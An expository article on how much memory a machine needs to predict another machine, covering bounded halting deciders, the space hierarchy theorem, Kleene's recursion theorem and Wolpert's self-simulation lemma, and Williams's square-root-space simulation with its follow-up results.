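The searcher also has to recognise the target's starting state. This is easy if the target starts with blank working memory. Otherwise the searcher needs to reread the starting state from a read-only input, because keeping its own copy would double the memory again. If nobody knows in advance how much memory the target will use, a similar backward search described by Ranjan and colleagues can find out. It starts from states in which the target is about to use one more square of tape.

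This method saves memory but can take much longer. The example machine gets from 6 to 0 in three steps, while the search takes nine. In a large machine, the tree can contain nearly all 2^N states, and the searcher may have to visit most of them even if the target halts almost immediately.

### The least memory a decider can use

Sipser's method needs only about as much memory as the target. A finite version of the diagonal argument shows that no method can work with much less.

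Suppose program texts are on a read-only input, like a write-protected disk, and do not count towards memory. An N-bit program is any program that needs at most N bits of working memory, however long its text. Suppose also that H uses h bits of working memory and correctly determines, for every N-bit program, whether that program halts on its own text.

As before, D reads a program's text, runs H on it, and does the opposite of what H predicts. D needs the h bits that H uses, plus c more to start H and act on the answer. The number c is small and fixed, and does not depend on N or on the program D is reading.

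If h + c is at most N, D is an N-bit program, so H must be right about it. But when D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong. This is a contradiction, so h + c must be greater than N, and h must be greater than N − c. If c were 1,000 bits, a decider for every program that fits in the laptop's 137 billion bits of memory would need more than 137 billion minus 1,000 bits.

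| Method | Working memory for an N-bit target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting steps | about 2N bits | 2^N steps if the target never halts |
| Two copies at different speeds | about 2N bits | until the target halts or the copies meet |
| Searching backwards | about N bits | up to about 2^N steps, even for a target that halts quickly |
| Any method that is always right | more than N − c bits | no limit assumed |

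The decider's memory therefore has to be close in size to the target's. If both machines have the same design, the backward search needs N bits plus some for bookkeeping, mainly 64 bits for undoing an instruction and a few records of its place in the program text. Each record takes about 37 bits if the text is as long as the laptop's memory. A 16-gigabyte laptop with perhaps a few thousand extra bits could, in principle, decide halting for every program that fits in an otherwise identical laptop without them.

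The finite diagonal argument covers predictors that the pigeonhole argument does not. Even if H can reread D's text and run without limit, and only has to give a one-bit answer, it still needs nearly N bits of memory.

D contains its own copy of H, so it also does not need to receive H's forecast from outside. Unlike people and devices that contradict a forecast only after receiving it, D would make H wrong even if the forecast were kept secret. A larger decider can be right about D, but the same construction would produce another program that the larger decider gets wrong, unless that program is too big for the larger decider to cover.

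A decider that can answer "don't know" may be much smaller. It would have to give that answer for D and for the endless variants of D made by adding useless instructions. It might still be right about most programs people write.

### The space hierarchy theorem

Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis (1965), in *Hierarchies of memory limited computations*, proved a more general result, the space hierarchy theorem, which covers yes-or-no questions other than halting. It compares two limits on working memory, R(n) and S(n), which may grow with the length n of the input. If R(n)/S(n) approaches zero as n increases, some problem can be solved within S(n) but not within R(n). For example, if R(n) is n and S(n) is n², the ratio is 1/n, so some problem can be solved within n² but not within n.

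Doubling the memory is not enough for this form of the theorem, because the ratio of the smaller limit to the larger stays at one half. The theorem measures memory in squares of tape, and a Turing machine can halve the number of squares it needs by using a larger alphabet in which each symbol stands for two old ones. Counting bits and fixing the machine's design gives a much finer result, in which the difference between the two limits only has to grow faster than the logarithm of the memory and input length combined.

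The proof constructs a machine whose answer differs from that of each machine that keeps to the smaller limit on at least one input. It reads a program's text, marks off S(n) squares of tape, and simulates the program running on that text within those squares. If the program answers "yes", the machine answers "no"; otherwise it answers "yes". It can detect endless loops by counting steps or by using Sipser's search.

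This works only if the simulation fits within S(n). Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, explain that simulating a program takes only a constant multiple of the memory needed to run it. That constant may be large for some programs, but because R(n)/S(n) approaches zero, the simulation fits once the input is long enough. Padding the program's text with useless symbols makes the input longer. The machine must also be able to mark off S(n) squares without using more than that, which is possible for most ordinary limits. Fortnow and Homer note that the corresponding theorem for time needs a wider gap between the two limits.

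The theorem also limits prediction. Suppose a predictor with R(n) memory could correctly forecast the constructed machine's answer for every input. It would then solve the same problem within R(n) memory, which the theorem rules out. So for some machines, no predictor with substantially less memory can forecast every answer correctly, however long it runs.

A smaller machine can still predict some machines with more memory. For example, a program might fill 16 gigabytes with copies of its input and then print the input's first letter, which a predictor could do with a few bits. Stearns and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some problems need the larger memory, but it does not show whether a particular program solves one of them.

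For many ordinary problems, nobody has been able to settle this. Fortnow and Homer describe the class L, which contains the problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that means a fixed multiple of about 20 bits. Every problem in L also belongs to the class P, which contains the problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists believed that some problems in P need more memory than L allows, but when Fortnow and Homer wrote in 2002, nobody had proved this for any problem in P.

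## The view that a machine can simulate itself

In the halting proof, the program D receives its own text as input. A program can also produce its own text without help and then do anything with it that it could do with another program's text, including run it.

At first this looks impossible. To print the word "hello", a program can contain an instruction to print, followed by the word in quotation marks. A program that printed itself in this way would need a quotation that included the instruction and the quotation itself, so the text would never end. This one-line program in the language Python avoids the problem:

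```
a = 'a = %r; print(a %% a)'; print(a % a)
```

The first half stores a text of 21 characters under the name `a`. The second half prints that text, replacing `%r` with a copy of the text in quotation marks and the double percent sign with a single one. Replacing the two characters of `%r` with the 23 of the quoted copy and dropping one percent sign gives 21 − 2 + 23 − 1 = 41 characters, which exactly match the program. The program quotes only a pattern with a gap in it, not its whole text, and uses the quotation twice, first as the pattern and then as the material that fills the gap.

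John von Neumann used the same technique in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. One part of the machine builds whatever a description specifies, and another part copies a description without interpreting it. The machine carries a description of all its parts except the description itself. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine. According to Wolpert, this design answered people who had argued that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself.

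### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a general version in 1938, known as the second recursion theorem. Write T^e(x) for the result of running the program with text e on input x. The theorem states that for any computable task Q(x, y) there is a program e such that

T^e(x) = Q(x, e) for every x.

For any task that takes an input x and the text of a program y, the theorem guarantees a program that receives only x and performs the task with its own text as y. For example, if the task is to count the characters in y, some program prints its own length.

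The proof takes three steps.

1. For any program text t, let S(t) be the text of a new program that contains t as stored data and, on input x, runs t on the pair (t, x). Producing S(t) from t is simple text editing, so a program can do it.
2. The task "given t and x, work out Q(x, S(t))" is therefore computable, and some program k performs it.
3. Let e be S(k). Running e on x means running k on the pair (k, x), which gives Q(x, S(k)), and that is Q(x, e).

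The text k appears twice in the last step, as the program to run and as the data it runs on, just as the Python program uses its stored text twice. Wolpert quotes the logician Yiannis Moschovakis, who wrote that the proof "has always seemed too short and tricky". When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had fiddled around.

### A program that runs a copy of itself

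If Q is the task of simulating program y on input x, the theorem yields a program that simulates itself. The program writes out its own text, sets up a record of a machine whose memory is blank except for this text, and then simulates that machine step by step. The simulated machine runs the same program, so it also writes out its text and starts to simulate a copy, which does the same.

Suppose the program needs ten steps to simulate one step of the copy. The table shows how far each copy has got when the outermost program reaches step 1,000,000. The middle column ignores the time needed to write out the text, and the right-hand column allows 1,000 steps for it.

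| Machine | Step reached, no set-up time | Step reached, 1,000 steps of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost program | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| First copy | 100,000 | 99,900 |
| Second copy | 10,000 | 9,890 |
| Third copy | 1,000 | 889, still writing out its text |
| Fourth copy | 100 | does not exist yet |
| Fifth copy | 10 | does not exist yet |
| Sixth copy | 1 | does not exist yet |

The nesting is finite at every moment, and adding one more level takes about ten times as long as the whole run so far. Every copy passes through exactly the same states as the outermost program, but later, and the delay keeps growing. At step 1,000,000 the first copy is about 900,000 steps behind, and at step 10,000,000 about 9,000,000.

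A program can simulate itself for any number of steps, but it cannot compute its final answer by first running a copy of itself to completion. Suppose the program ran its copy until the copy halted, then printed the copy's answer plus one. If the program halted with the answer 7, its copy would also have answered 7, and the program would have printed 8. This is a contradiction, so the program cannot halt.

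Memory use grows slowly as the program runs. If each level adds a fixed amount c for its text and bookkeeping, the memory M(t) in use at step t is M(t/10) + c, so the total is c times the number of levels. If c is one kilobyte and the program runs a billion steps per second, then after 32 years it would have fifteen copies running inside it and would be using about sixteen kilobytes. If the program stored its copy's memory less efficiently, with two bits for each bit of the copy, the memory in use would roughly double with every level, but it would still take some 350 million years to fill the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

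This is consistent with the counting argument, by which a laptop cannot represent every state of an identical laptop and have even one bit left over, because the self-simulating program visits very few of the possible states. Nearly all the memory stays blank throughout any realistic run, and recording that the rest is blank takes little memory.

The conflict arises only when the memory fills. The outermost program always contains one more level than its copy, so it runs out of room first, while the copy still has room for another. To simulate the copy until its memory is full, the laptop would need 16 gigabytes for the copy and another kilobyte for itself.

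### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

Wolpert applies the recursion theorem to whole universes in an article on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computation on somebody's computer (*Journal of Physics: Complexity*, November 2025). His model universe consists of a computer and an environment, which is everything outside the computer, including the people who run it. Time passes in steps, and the starting state determines everything that follows.

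Wolpert makes two main assumptions. One is that a Turing machine could compute the state of the universe at any later time from its starting state. The other is that the computer inside the universe can run any program a Turing machine can, if the program is in its memory at the start and it reads the data from its environment. He does not claim that either assumption holds for our universe.

Let g(Δt, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time Δt if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. Once somebody has fixed Δt, this is a computable task with a program text as one of its inputs, which is what the recursion theorem requires. There is therefore a program n* with

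T^n*(w) = g(Δt, w, n*) for every w.

If the computer starts with n*, it eventually halts with the complete state of the universe at time Δt in its memory, including the computer's own state then. Wolpert calls this the self-simulation lemma. The program contains the value of Δt, so simulating a different moment generally requires a different program, although a single procedure can construct all of them.

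Wolpert also proved that a computer calculating the state of the whole universe, itself included, at time Δt always finishes after Δt. If it had finished by Δt, its memory at that time would consist of a description of the environment and a description of that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. If Δt is one hour, the computer takes more than an hour to finish, and the result describes the computer as it was at one hour, still running the calculation.

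The lemma is easier to satisfy than its name suggests. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer reads in the starting state of its environment and then, cut off from the outside, only counts steps until Δt. Its own state at that moment is easy to write down, because it consists of the stored data, the final count and which instruction comes next. The computer then calculates the environment's state at Δt and adds this to its tape. The tape now holds the correct description of the universe at Δt, yet the computer has never simulated a copy of itself. Wolpert grants that one might call this a mild form of cheating.

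Another example spreads the work over the computer's whole run. The computer starts with the environment's initial state on its tape. In each round, it adds a note of its current instruction and works out the environment's present state. The tape then describes the universe as it was when the round began. The old record stays in place as the first part of the new one, so the computer never stores its past twice, but it can never erase anything. If the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and the note takes ten, successive records have 1,000, 2,010 and 3,020 bits, and they keep growing for as long as the computer runs. The records describe only some moments, because the universe keeps changing while the computer calculates.

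These examples count against Wolpert's conclusion that, if the lemma applied to us, there would be an infinite regress of copies of each person, inside computers inside computers. A computation that halts has time for only finitely many nested copies, and the counting example has none. The lemma establishes that a computer can end up with a correct record of its universe's past state, including its own.

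The environment has finitely many states, but the computer's memory can grow without limit. The lemma does not require unlimited memory for a single choice of Δt, because the program halts and so uses only a finite amount. Wolpert points out that a universe can simulate itself up to a given time if its computer can run the program for that time, even if there are other programs it cannot run. But no fixed amount of memory is enough for every Δt, because a computer in a universe with finitely many states either halts before a state repeats or never halts.

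Wolpert also drew several impossibility results from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. He concluded that no general method can determine whether one universe can simulate another, or whether a universe can simulate itself. He also concluded that a universe's inhabitants can never be sure that a self-simulation accurate so far will stay accurate.

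The first of these is weaker than it sounds. A program describes a universe in Wolpert's sense only if it halts on every input, and no method can check that for all programs. Wolpert had already proved that a universe with a fully general computer can simulate every universe whose evolution is computable. For such a universe, the only undecidable question is whether a given program describes a universe. When both computers have fixed memory, Rice's theorem does not apply, and someone with enough time could settle these questions by going through the states.

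### Arguments from infinite regress

The usual objection to self-simulation is that it would never end, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on. Akl (2020), in *A Map of England, the Simulator Simulated, and Nonuniversality in Computation*, traces this idea to the American philosopher Josiah Royce, who in 1899 imagined a perfectly detailed map of England drawn on a flat piece of English ground. The map is part of the landscape, so it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, without end.

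An actual map could hold only a few nested pictures of itself. England is roughly 600 kilometres from end to end, so at a scale of one to a thousand the map would be 600 metres long. Its picture of itself would measure 60 centimetres, and the next three pictures 0.6 millimetres, 0.6 micrometres and 0.6 nanometres. The last is only a few atoms wide. A perfect map would need infinitely fine detail, and would need it all at once because it has to show England as it is now.

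Suppose instead that the surveyors redraw the map every January to show England as it was the year before. The first map shows a country with no map in it, the second shows a country containing the first map, and the third shows a country containing the second. After five years there are five levels, all finished and correct. The self-simulating program avoids the regress in the same way. Each copy shows an earlier stage of the machine that contains it, so the number of levels is finite at any one time, even if the process never ends.

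Akl uses the regress to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that no universal computer can exist. He writes U[C] for a universal computer U simulating a computation C that halts, and asks what could simulate U[C]. If U does it, he finds that each expansion of the resulting expression introduces another U, without end. If a more powerful computer does it, that computer needs a still more powerful one to simulate it. Akl considers both outcomes absurd.

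The mistake is in how he expands the expression. C consists of a computer M and its input I, so U[C] is U working on the pair (M, I). To simulate this, U needs a description of U and that same pair, which gives U(U, (M, I)). Akl writes U(U, U[C]), putting the entire simulation where the input should be. This adds one U too many, and each further substitution adds another. Written correctly, the expression has two Us and ends there. If C takes 1,000 steps and each level is ten times slower than the one inside it, U finishes after 10,000 steps, and the U that simulates it finishes after 100,000. (Akl has other arguments against universal computers, such as ones based on variables that change over time, and they do not depend on this regress.)

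Wolpert describes a case that does lead to an infinite regress. If U were given as input everything it needed to simulate its own current run, that input would have to include a description of itself. It would be infinitely long, and no machine could finish reading it. The recursion theorem avoids this because the program computes its own text instead of receiving it as input. The resulting program may run forever, but that doesn't make self-simulation impossible, just as counting up from zero is possible even though a program that does it never stops.

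A more physical objection applies to a computer that simulates the universe it is part of. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, argue that an accurate simulation becomes more complex as entropy rises in the simulated universe, and so needs more and more resources. A computer that obeys the same physical laws as that universe and is smaller than it will eventually run out of them. That would halt every simulation further down a chain of nested simulations, unless an outside programmer stepped in.

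This argument rests on limited memory, not on an infinite regress, so a time lag alone does not answer it. For a machine with fixed memory, the argument is largely right. As Neukart and colleagues describe, the self-simulating program on a laptop ends when the outermost level runs out of memory, which stops everything inside it too. Entropy also matters, as they suggest. A disordered memory takes a much longer description than a blank one, so a simulator that starts with plenty of memory can run out as its target becomes more disordered. How soon this happens depends on the target. The laptop would last far longer than anyone could wait, because its program leaves nearly all of its memory blank. A small computer trying to record every particle of a disordered universe would have too little memory from the start.

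Wolpert's lemma does not contradict this, because it allows memory to grow and he did not investigate whether our physics permits such a computer. He also uses the lemma against an informal argument that each level in a chain of simulations must be weaker than the one above it, so the lowest level must be too weak to simulate anything. His objection depends on memory being able to grow, which makes all the levels equally powerful and the inner ones just slower. With fixed memory, either the nesting must stop when the spare memory runs out, or each inner machine must be smaller than the one outside it.

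### What a machine with fixed memory can hold of itself

A finite machine can store its own program more easily than anything else about itself. The self-printing program works as well on a laptop as on a Turing machine, though in practice a program on a laptop can usually read its own file. The program's text is also enough to reconstruct an earlier state, as the lagging copy shows, if the machine started with a blank memory and has received no input since.

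A machine can also hold a summary of its current state. The task manager on a laptop lists how much memory each running program is using, including the task manager itself. The list condenses billions of bits into a few kilobytes and leaves out nearly everything, but it is enough for someone who only wants to know why the laptop is slow. The figures are also slightly out of date, because drawing the list uses memory too.

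Storing a complete past state takes more room. A program that is using seven of the 16 gigabytes can copy all seven into the unused part. The copying routine changes its own counters as it runs, so the copy can match the memory only as it was when copying began. If the program is using 12 gigabytes, the copy has to be compressed into less than four, which is possible only if the contents are repetitive.

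A machine can hold a full description of its own present state only in special cases. If its memory contains the self-printing program and is otherwise blank, the program is in a sense a complete description of the memory's contents, apart from the blanks. But reading that description requires running the program, which changes the memory. The counting argument rules out keeping a complete description alongside other work in every state the machine might enter. When all 137 billion bits are in use and no shorter rule generates their contents, a second record of them has to be stored on another machine.

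## The view that less memory is enough if more time is spent

A machine without room to store a result can often recompute it when needed. A predictor can therefore work with less memory than its target if it takes more time.

Suppose a target program makes a list of a thousand numbers, starting with 1. It gets each subsequent number by squaring the previous one, adding one, and keeping the last six digits, so the list begins 1, 2, 5, 26, 677. Then it prints the list backwards. The target stores all thousand numbers because it has to print the last one first and cannot always work out the previous number from the current one, since two different numbers can produce the same next number.

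A predictor can produce the same output while storing only one number and two counters. It starts from 1, computes up to the thousandth number and prints it, then starts again from 1 to compute and print the 999th, and so on. This predictor applies the rule 499,500 times, compared with 999 times for the target.

As a compromise, the predictor can store only every 32nd number on a first pass, 32 in all. It then rebuilds the list one stretch at a time, starting with the last, and each stretch needs room for at most 31 more numbers. It never holds more than 63 numbers and applies the rule fewer than 2,000 times, so doubling the time cuts the memory by a factor of about 16.

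The compromise works well because each number depends only on the one before it. But an ordinary program may at any step read a value it wrote long ago, and recomputing that value may require others it wrote even earlier.

### Pebbles and the t/log t bound

A Turing machine that runs for t steps can write on at most t squares of each of its tapes, so a simulator never needs much more than t squares. Most attempts to use fewer concern multitape machines, which have a fixed number of tapes, each with its own head. As Ryan Williams (2025) recounts in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved in 1975 that about t/log t squares are enough to simulate any multitape machine. For a run of a trillion steps, the base-two logarithm of t is about 40, so their method needs about 25 billion squares, ignoring constant factors, while the simulated machine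 may have used a trillion.

They cut the run into blocks of steps and drew a graph with a dot for each block and an arrow from each block to every later block that uses its results. Simulating the run then resembles a game in which a pebble on a dot means that the block's results are in memory. The player may put a pebble on a dot only if every dot with an arrow into it has one, may remove pebbles at any time, and wins by putting one on the last dot. Removing a pebble and putting it back later means recomputing the block. The simulator needs less memory if the player can win with fewer pebbles.

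Theorists had known since 1979 that pebbling alone could not beat t/log t, according to *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), notes on a talk Williams gave in April 2025. As far as anyone knew, a simulator could save a logarithmic factor and probably no more. Williams says it was a common belief for decades that no method could get down to, say, t^0.99 squares, and some researchers had assumed this in their own theorems.

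One-tape machines were an exception, because Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman had shown in 1968 that √t squares are enough to simulate t steps of one. In t steps the head crosses boundaries between squares at most t times, so among any √t neighbouring boundaries, at least one has no more than √t crossings. A simulator can split the tape at such boundaries and record what happens at each crossing instead of keeping the whole tape. *Is Space a Stronger Resource than Time?* (2010) describes a later result by Ibarra and Moran, who showed that a simulation using √t squares can take only t^(3/2) steps. Ignoring constants, a trillion steps can be simulated with a million squares in 10^18 steps.

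The exception did not help much with realistic programs, because one-tape machines are slow. To compare the two halves of a long text, a one-tape machine has to move its head back and forth between them, whereas a two-tape machine can copy one half to its other tape and read both together.

### Williams's theorem

Williams proved that if a target multitape machine answers a yes-or-no question in t steps, where t is at least the length of the input, another machine can find the same answer using at most a constant multiple of √(t log t) squares of working memory. The constant depends on the target's design but not on t. Ignoring constants, the bound for t = 10^12 is about 6.3 million squares, while the target may have used up to 10^12.

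The proof begins like the one from 1975, by dividing the run into time blocks of b steps and each tape into tape blocks of b squares. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had shown how to adjust any multitape machine so that its heads move from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block. The adjusted machine needs one extra tape and takes longer by a constant factor.

To redo one time block, a simulator needs the machine's internal condition and head positions from the end of the previous time block, and the contents of the tape block under each head as they were when that head last left it. Suppose the head of a one-tape machine spends five successive time blocks in tape blocks 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The fourth time block depends on the third, for the machine's condition and head position, and on the second, which was the last to write on tape block 2. The fifth depends on the fourth and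 the first. However long the run is, a time block never depends on more than two earlier results for each tape.

Williams turned these dependencies into a tree. The result of the last time block is at the root, the results it depends on are its children, and so on back to the leaves, which hold pieces of the input or blank tape. If two later blocks depend on the same earlier block, the earlier one appears in the tree twice. In the example, the first time block appears three times and the second twice, so evaluating the tree means simulating eight blocks instead of five. The tree for a long run is far too large to write down, but the simulator can work out any part of it when needed.

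The shape of the tree depends on which tape blocks the heads will visit, and the simulator does not have this information in advance. But at the end of each time block, a head can only stay or move one tape block left or right, so a complete list of these movements takes less than two bits per tape for each time block. The simulator tries every possible list in turn. As it simulates each block, it checks whether the heads move as the list specifies. If they don't, it passes a failure mark up the tree to the root, so only the correct list yields an answer.

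In comments on *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, Oded Goldreich regards this reduction to a tree as the core of the result. He notes that the reduction is easier to see for a machine whose head movements depend only on the length of its input. Any multitape machine can be converted into such a machine, which is slower by a factor of log t. Williams used this conversion in a simpler version of his proof, where the simulation needs √t × log t squares. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) describes another way to build a tree, which Yakov Shalunov attributes to Michal Koucký. To simulate n steps, this method cuts out the stretch of tape around each head, simulates n/2 steps there, and then does the same around the heads' new positions for the other n/2.

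The tree on its own saves nothing. The obvious way to evaluate it is to go down one branch at a time and store intermediate results at every level. With t/b levels and about b bits at each, this takes about t bits, as much as the target may have used. The saving comes from an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 for what complexity theorists call the tree evaluation problem. It needs about b bits that all the levels share, plus only about log b bits for each level. Total memory is therefore about

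b + (t/b) × log b.

Short blocks make the tree too tall, and long blocks make the shared memory too large. The table gives the result for t = 10^12, ignoring constants.

| Block length b | Levels in the tree | Bits shared by all levels | Bits for the separate levels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 170 million | 170 million |
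| 6.3 million | 160,000 | 6.3 million | 3.6 million | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 billion | 30,000 | 1 billion |

The total is smallest when the two parts are about equal, which happens when b is around √(t log t).

### Reusing memory that already holds other data

Cook and Mertz's algorithm uses the same registers at every level of the tree, even while those registers hold data that is still needed at other levels. An example with single bits shows how this is possible. Here, bits are added without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0, and adding the same bit twice has no effect.

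Suppose a node's value is xy, the product of its two children's values, x and y. The simulator has three one-bit registers, A, B and C, all holding data that it must not lose. One procedure adds x to A, and another adds y to B. The simulator needs to add xy to C and leave A and B as they were. To do this, it adds the product of A and B to C four times, changing either A or B after each addition. In the table, A starts at 1, B starts at 0, and x and y are both 1.

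| Action | A | B | A × B, which goes into C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add x to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add y to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add x to A again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add y to B again | 1 | 0 | nothing more to add |

C has changed by 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is xy, and A and B hold their original bits again. This works whatever bits a and b were in A and B at the start. The four products are ab, (a + x)b, (a + x)(b + y) and a(b + y), and when they are multiplied out and added, everything cancels except xy.

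The procedures that add x and y can work the same way one level further down, with the three registers swapping roles, so no level needs its own registers.

In Williams's tree, the value of a node is a whole block of tape, not a product of two bits. Cook and Mertz express each bit of it as a polynomial P in the values of the node's children. They work in a finite number system in which adding anything to itself gives zero, and use a number ω whose powers return to 1 after exactly m steps. If the registers hold r₁ to r_d, the children's values are v₁ to v_d, and the degree of P is less than m, then

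P(v₁, …, v_d) = the sum of P(ωⁱr₁ + v₁, …, ωⁱr_d + v_d) over i = 1, …, m.

When the right-hand side is multiplied out, every term that contains an old register value also contains a power of ω, and those powers add up to zero over the m rounds. The part without register values appears m times. In this number system m is odd and equal terms cancel in pairs, so one copy remains, which is the value of the node.

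The simulator needs log b bits per level because it has to store only the current round and the current child.

### What the saving costs, and when it applies

Williams's simulation uses less memory but takes far more time. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives its running time as 2 to the power of a constant multiple of √(t log t), where t is the number of steps the target runs. For a target that runs for a trillion steps, and ignoring the constant, the simulation's running time is a number with 1.9 million digits. It takes this long because each node in the tree calls its children again in every round, which multiplies the number of calls by millions at each of the tree's 160,000 levels. No physical computer could finish such a calculation. The theorem shows that lack of memory alone does not prevent the prediction, but it does not provide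 a usable method.

The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, but a simulator could use it to find any chosen bit of the target's final memory by treating "is this bit a 1?" as the question. The simulator could not hold all of these bits at once, but it could print them one at a time, restarting the calculation for each bit, if the printed output does not count as memory.

The input does not count as memory either, but the simulator must be able to reread it at any time. If the target starts with its memory full of data, those data are part of the input and must remain available in read-only storage. A predictor that can read its target's starting state only once cannot use this method.

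Williams's simulator also saves no memory unless the target uses more than about √(t log t) squares, because otherwise ordinary step-by-step simulation takes less. Suppose a 16-gigabyte laptop were a multitape machine taking a billion steps per second. Ignoring constants, the simulator would need about 63 million bits to predict a day-long run and 1.3 billion bits for a year-long one. For runs longer than roughly 9,000 years, it would need more than the laptop's own 137 billion bits and would no longer save memory.

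But a laptop, unlike a multitape machine, has random access, so it can read any part of its memory in one step, whereas a tape head has to travel there. In a block of a million steps, a laptop program can read a million scattered places, each last changed in a different earlier block. A node of the tree might then have a million children instead of a handful, and Williams points out that even the record of which block depends on which would take too much memory. For random-access machines in general, the best bound he could cite was still t/log t.

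Converting the laptop's program to run on a multitape machine first does not help, because the conversion can turn t steps into about t², and the simulation would then need memory of about √(t² log t²), which is slightly more than t. The method works, with some extra logarithmic factors, if the simulator can calculate in little memory which addresses the program will use at each step. The textbook method of multiplying two tables of numbers meets this condition, since it reads the entries in the same order regardless of their values.

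Williams also covered machines whose tapes are d-dimensional grids instead of lines, which fall somewhere between machines with ordinary tapes and machines with random access. Ignoring constants, simulating t steps of such a machine takes at most (t log t)^(1 − 1/(d+1)) squares of memory. For a trillion steps, this bound is about 1.2 billion squares with two-dimensional tapes and 16 billion with three-dimensional ones, compared with 6.3 million with ordinary tapes. Recomputing saves less memory when the target can reach more memory in a given number of steps.

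### Why the older limits still hold

The counting argument applies to predictors that track every state of the target, which Williams's simulator does not. Most of the time, its registers hold a mixture of old contents and partial results, and nobody could read the target's current state from them. It also relies on rereading the input, which the counting argument does not allow. So a machine can predict the answer of a target that has far more memory than it does, though it cannot hold a full model of that target.

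The space hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need the larger memory however long the predictor runs. This is compatible with Williams's theorem because those problems take a long time to solve. Suppose a multitape machine could solve every problem that fits into s squares in at most s^1.9 steps. Williams's simulator could then solve all of them in about √(s^1.9 log s) squares, which is roughly s^0.95 and substantially less than s. That would contradict the hierarchy theorem, so some problems that fit into s squares must take more than s^1.9 steps. The same reasoning works for any exponent below two.

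One such problem is the halting problem with a memory limit. A machine is given a program, an input for that program, and a row of k marks, and must decide whether the program halts on that input without using more than k squares. Williams showed that no multitape machine can always do this within n^1.99 steps, where n is the length of everything the machine is given. Earlier proofs for multitape machines had shown only that some problems solvable in about n squares take at least n log n steps. In *Ryan Williams strikes again*, Scott Aaronson calls this approach "ironic complexity theory" because it uses a surprisingly good method for one task to prove that another is hard.

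Williams's theorem saves memory when simulating programs that write a great deal and stop fairly soon. But when a machine with N bits of memory runs for t steps, and t is much larger than N², √(t log t) is larger than N, so the theorem saves no memory over step-by-step simulation. The finite diagonal argument shows that a decider that is right about every N-bit program needs almost N bits itself. Williams's theorem does not change this result, because the decider must also be right about programs that use their memory for very long runs.

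### Results since 2025

Nobody knows whether √(t log t) is the best possible bound. Williams showed that it would fall to √t if an algorithm could solve tree evaluation in memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A later preprint claimed to reach √t by rearranging the tree to have far fewer levels, but its author withdrew it.

Williams explains that the theorem cannot be applied directly to its own time blocks to save more memory. Each block is a run of b steps, so the simulator would have to treat it as a smaller computation, divide it into blocks, and repeat the process inside those. But Cook and Mertz's algorithm has to evaluate each block's polynomial at points where the inputs are not ordinary bits, and simulating the machine for b steps does not provide those values.

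Henzinger and colleagues removed the logarithm by letting the simulator borrow memory that already holds other data, such as a laptop's full disk. The simulator may change those data while it works, but it must restore every bit at the end. This is called catalytic computing, because a chemical catalyst also comes out of a reaction unchanged. Harry Buhrman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and the trick with registers A, B and C is a small example of it.

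With borrowed memory, Henzinger and colleagues can simulate t steps using about √t bits of free memory, and the time falls to 2 to the power of a constant multiple of √t. However, the borrowed memory grows as 2 to the power of a constant multiple of t^ε, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. For long enough runs, this is more than t, and so more than all the memory the target could have used. Borrowing therefore helps a predictor that has little free memory and a lot of occupied memory, but it does not allow a small machine to predict a larger one.

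Other work covers more kinds of target machine. In a 2026 invited talk, *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams surveyed the theorem and outlined generalisations beyond multitape machines that he had proved with Danil Sibgatullin, in a paper yet to appear. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) shows that an ordinary deterministic machine can use about t/√(log t) squares to find the answers of machines that make random choices and may occasionally be wrong. The same bound holds for quantum computers. For a trillion steps, it is about 160 billion squares, a saving of only a factor of six.

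The result that would matter most for real computers is in an OpenAI manuscript, *Simulating One-Tape Time in Two-Fifths-Power Space* (September 2026). According to Henzinger and colleagues, it reports a way to simulate t steps of a one-tape machine in about t^(2/5) squares, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous figure was √t, which Hopcroft and Ullman proved in 1968. For a trillion steps, the new figure is about 63,000 squares instead of a million. A one-tape machine can imitate t steps of a random-access machine in about t² steps, so the result would also allow random-access machines to be simulated in about t^(4/5) squares, or 4 billion for a trillion steps. Williams had listed as open questions whether one-tape machines could be simulated in a smaller power of t than √t, and random-access machines in any power below t.

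Nobody seems to have published an independent check of this proof. Henzinger and colleagues cite the manuscript as part of OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, which contains 722 papers by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that some of the papers come with proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line, and that OpenAI acknowledged possible errors in the others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers that lack Lean proofs.

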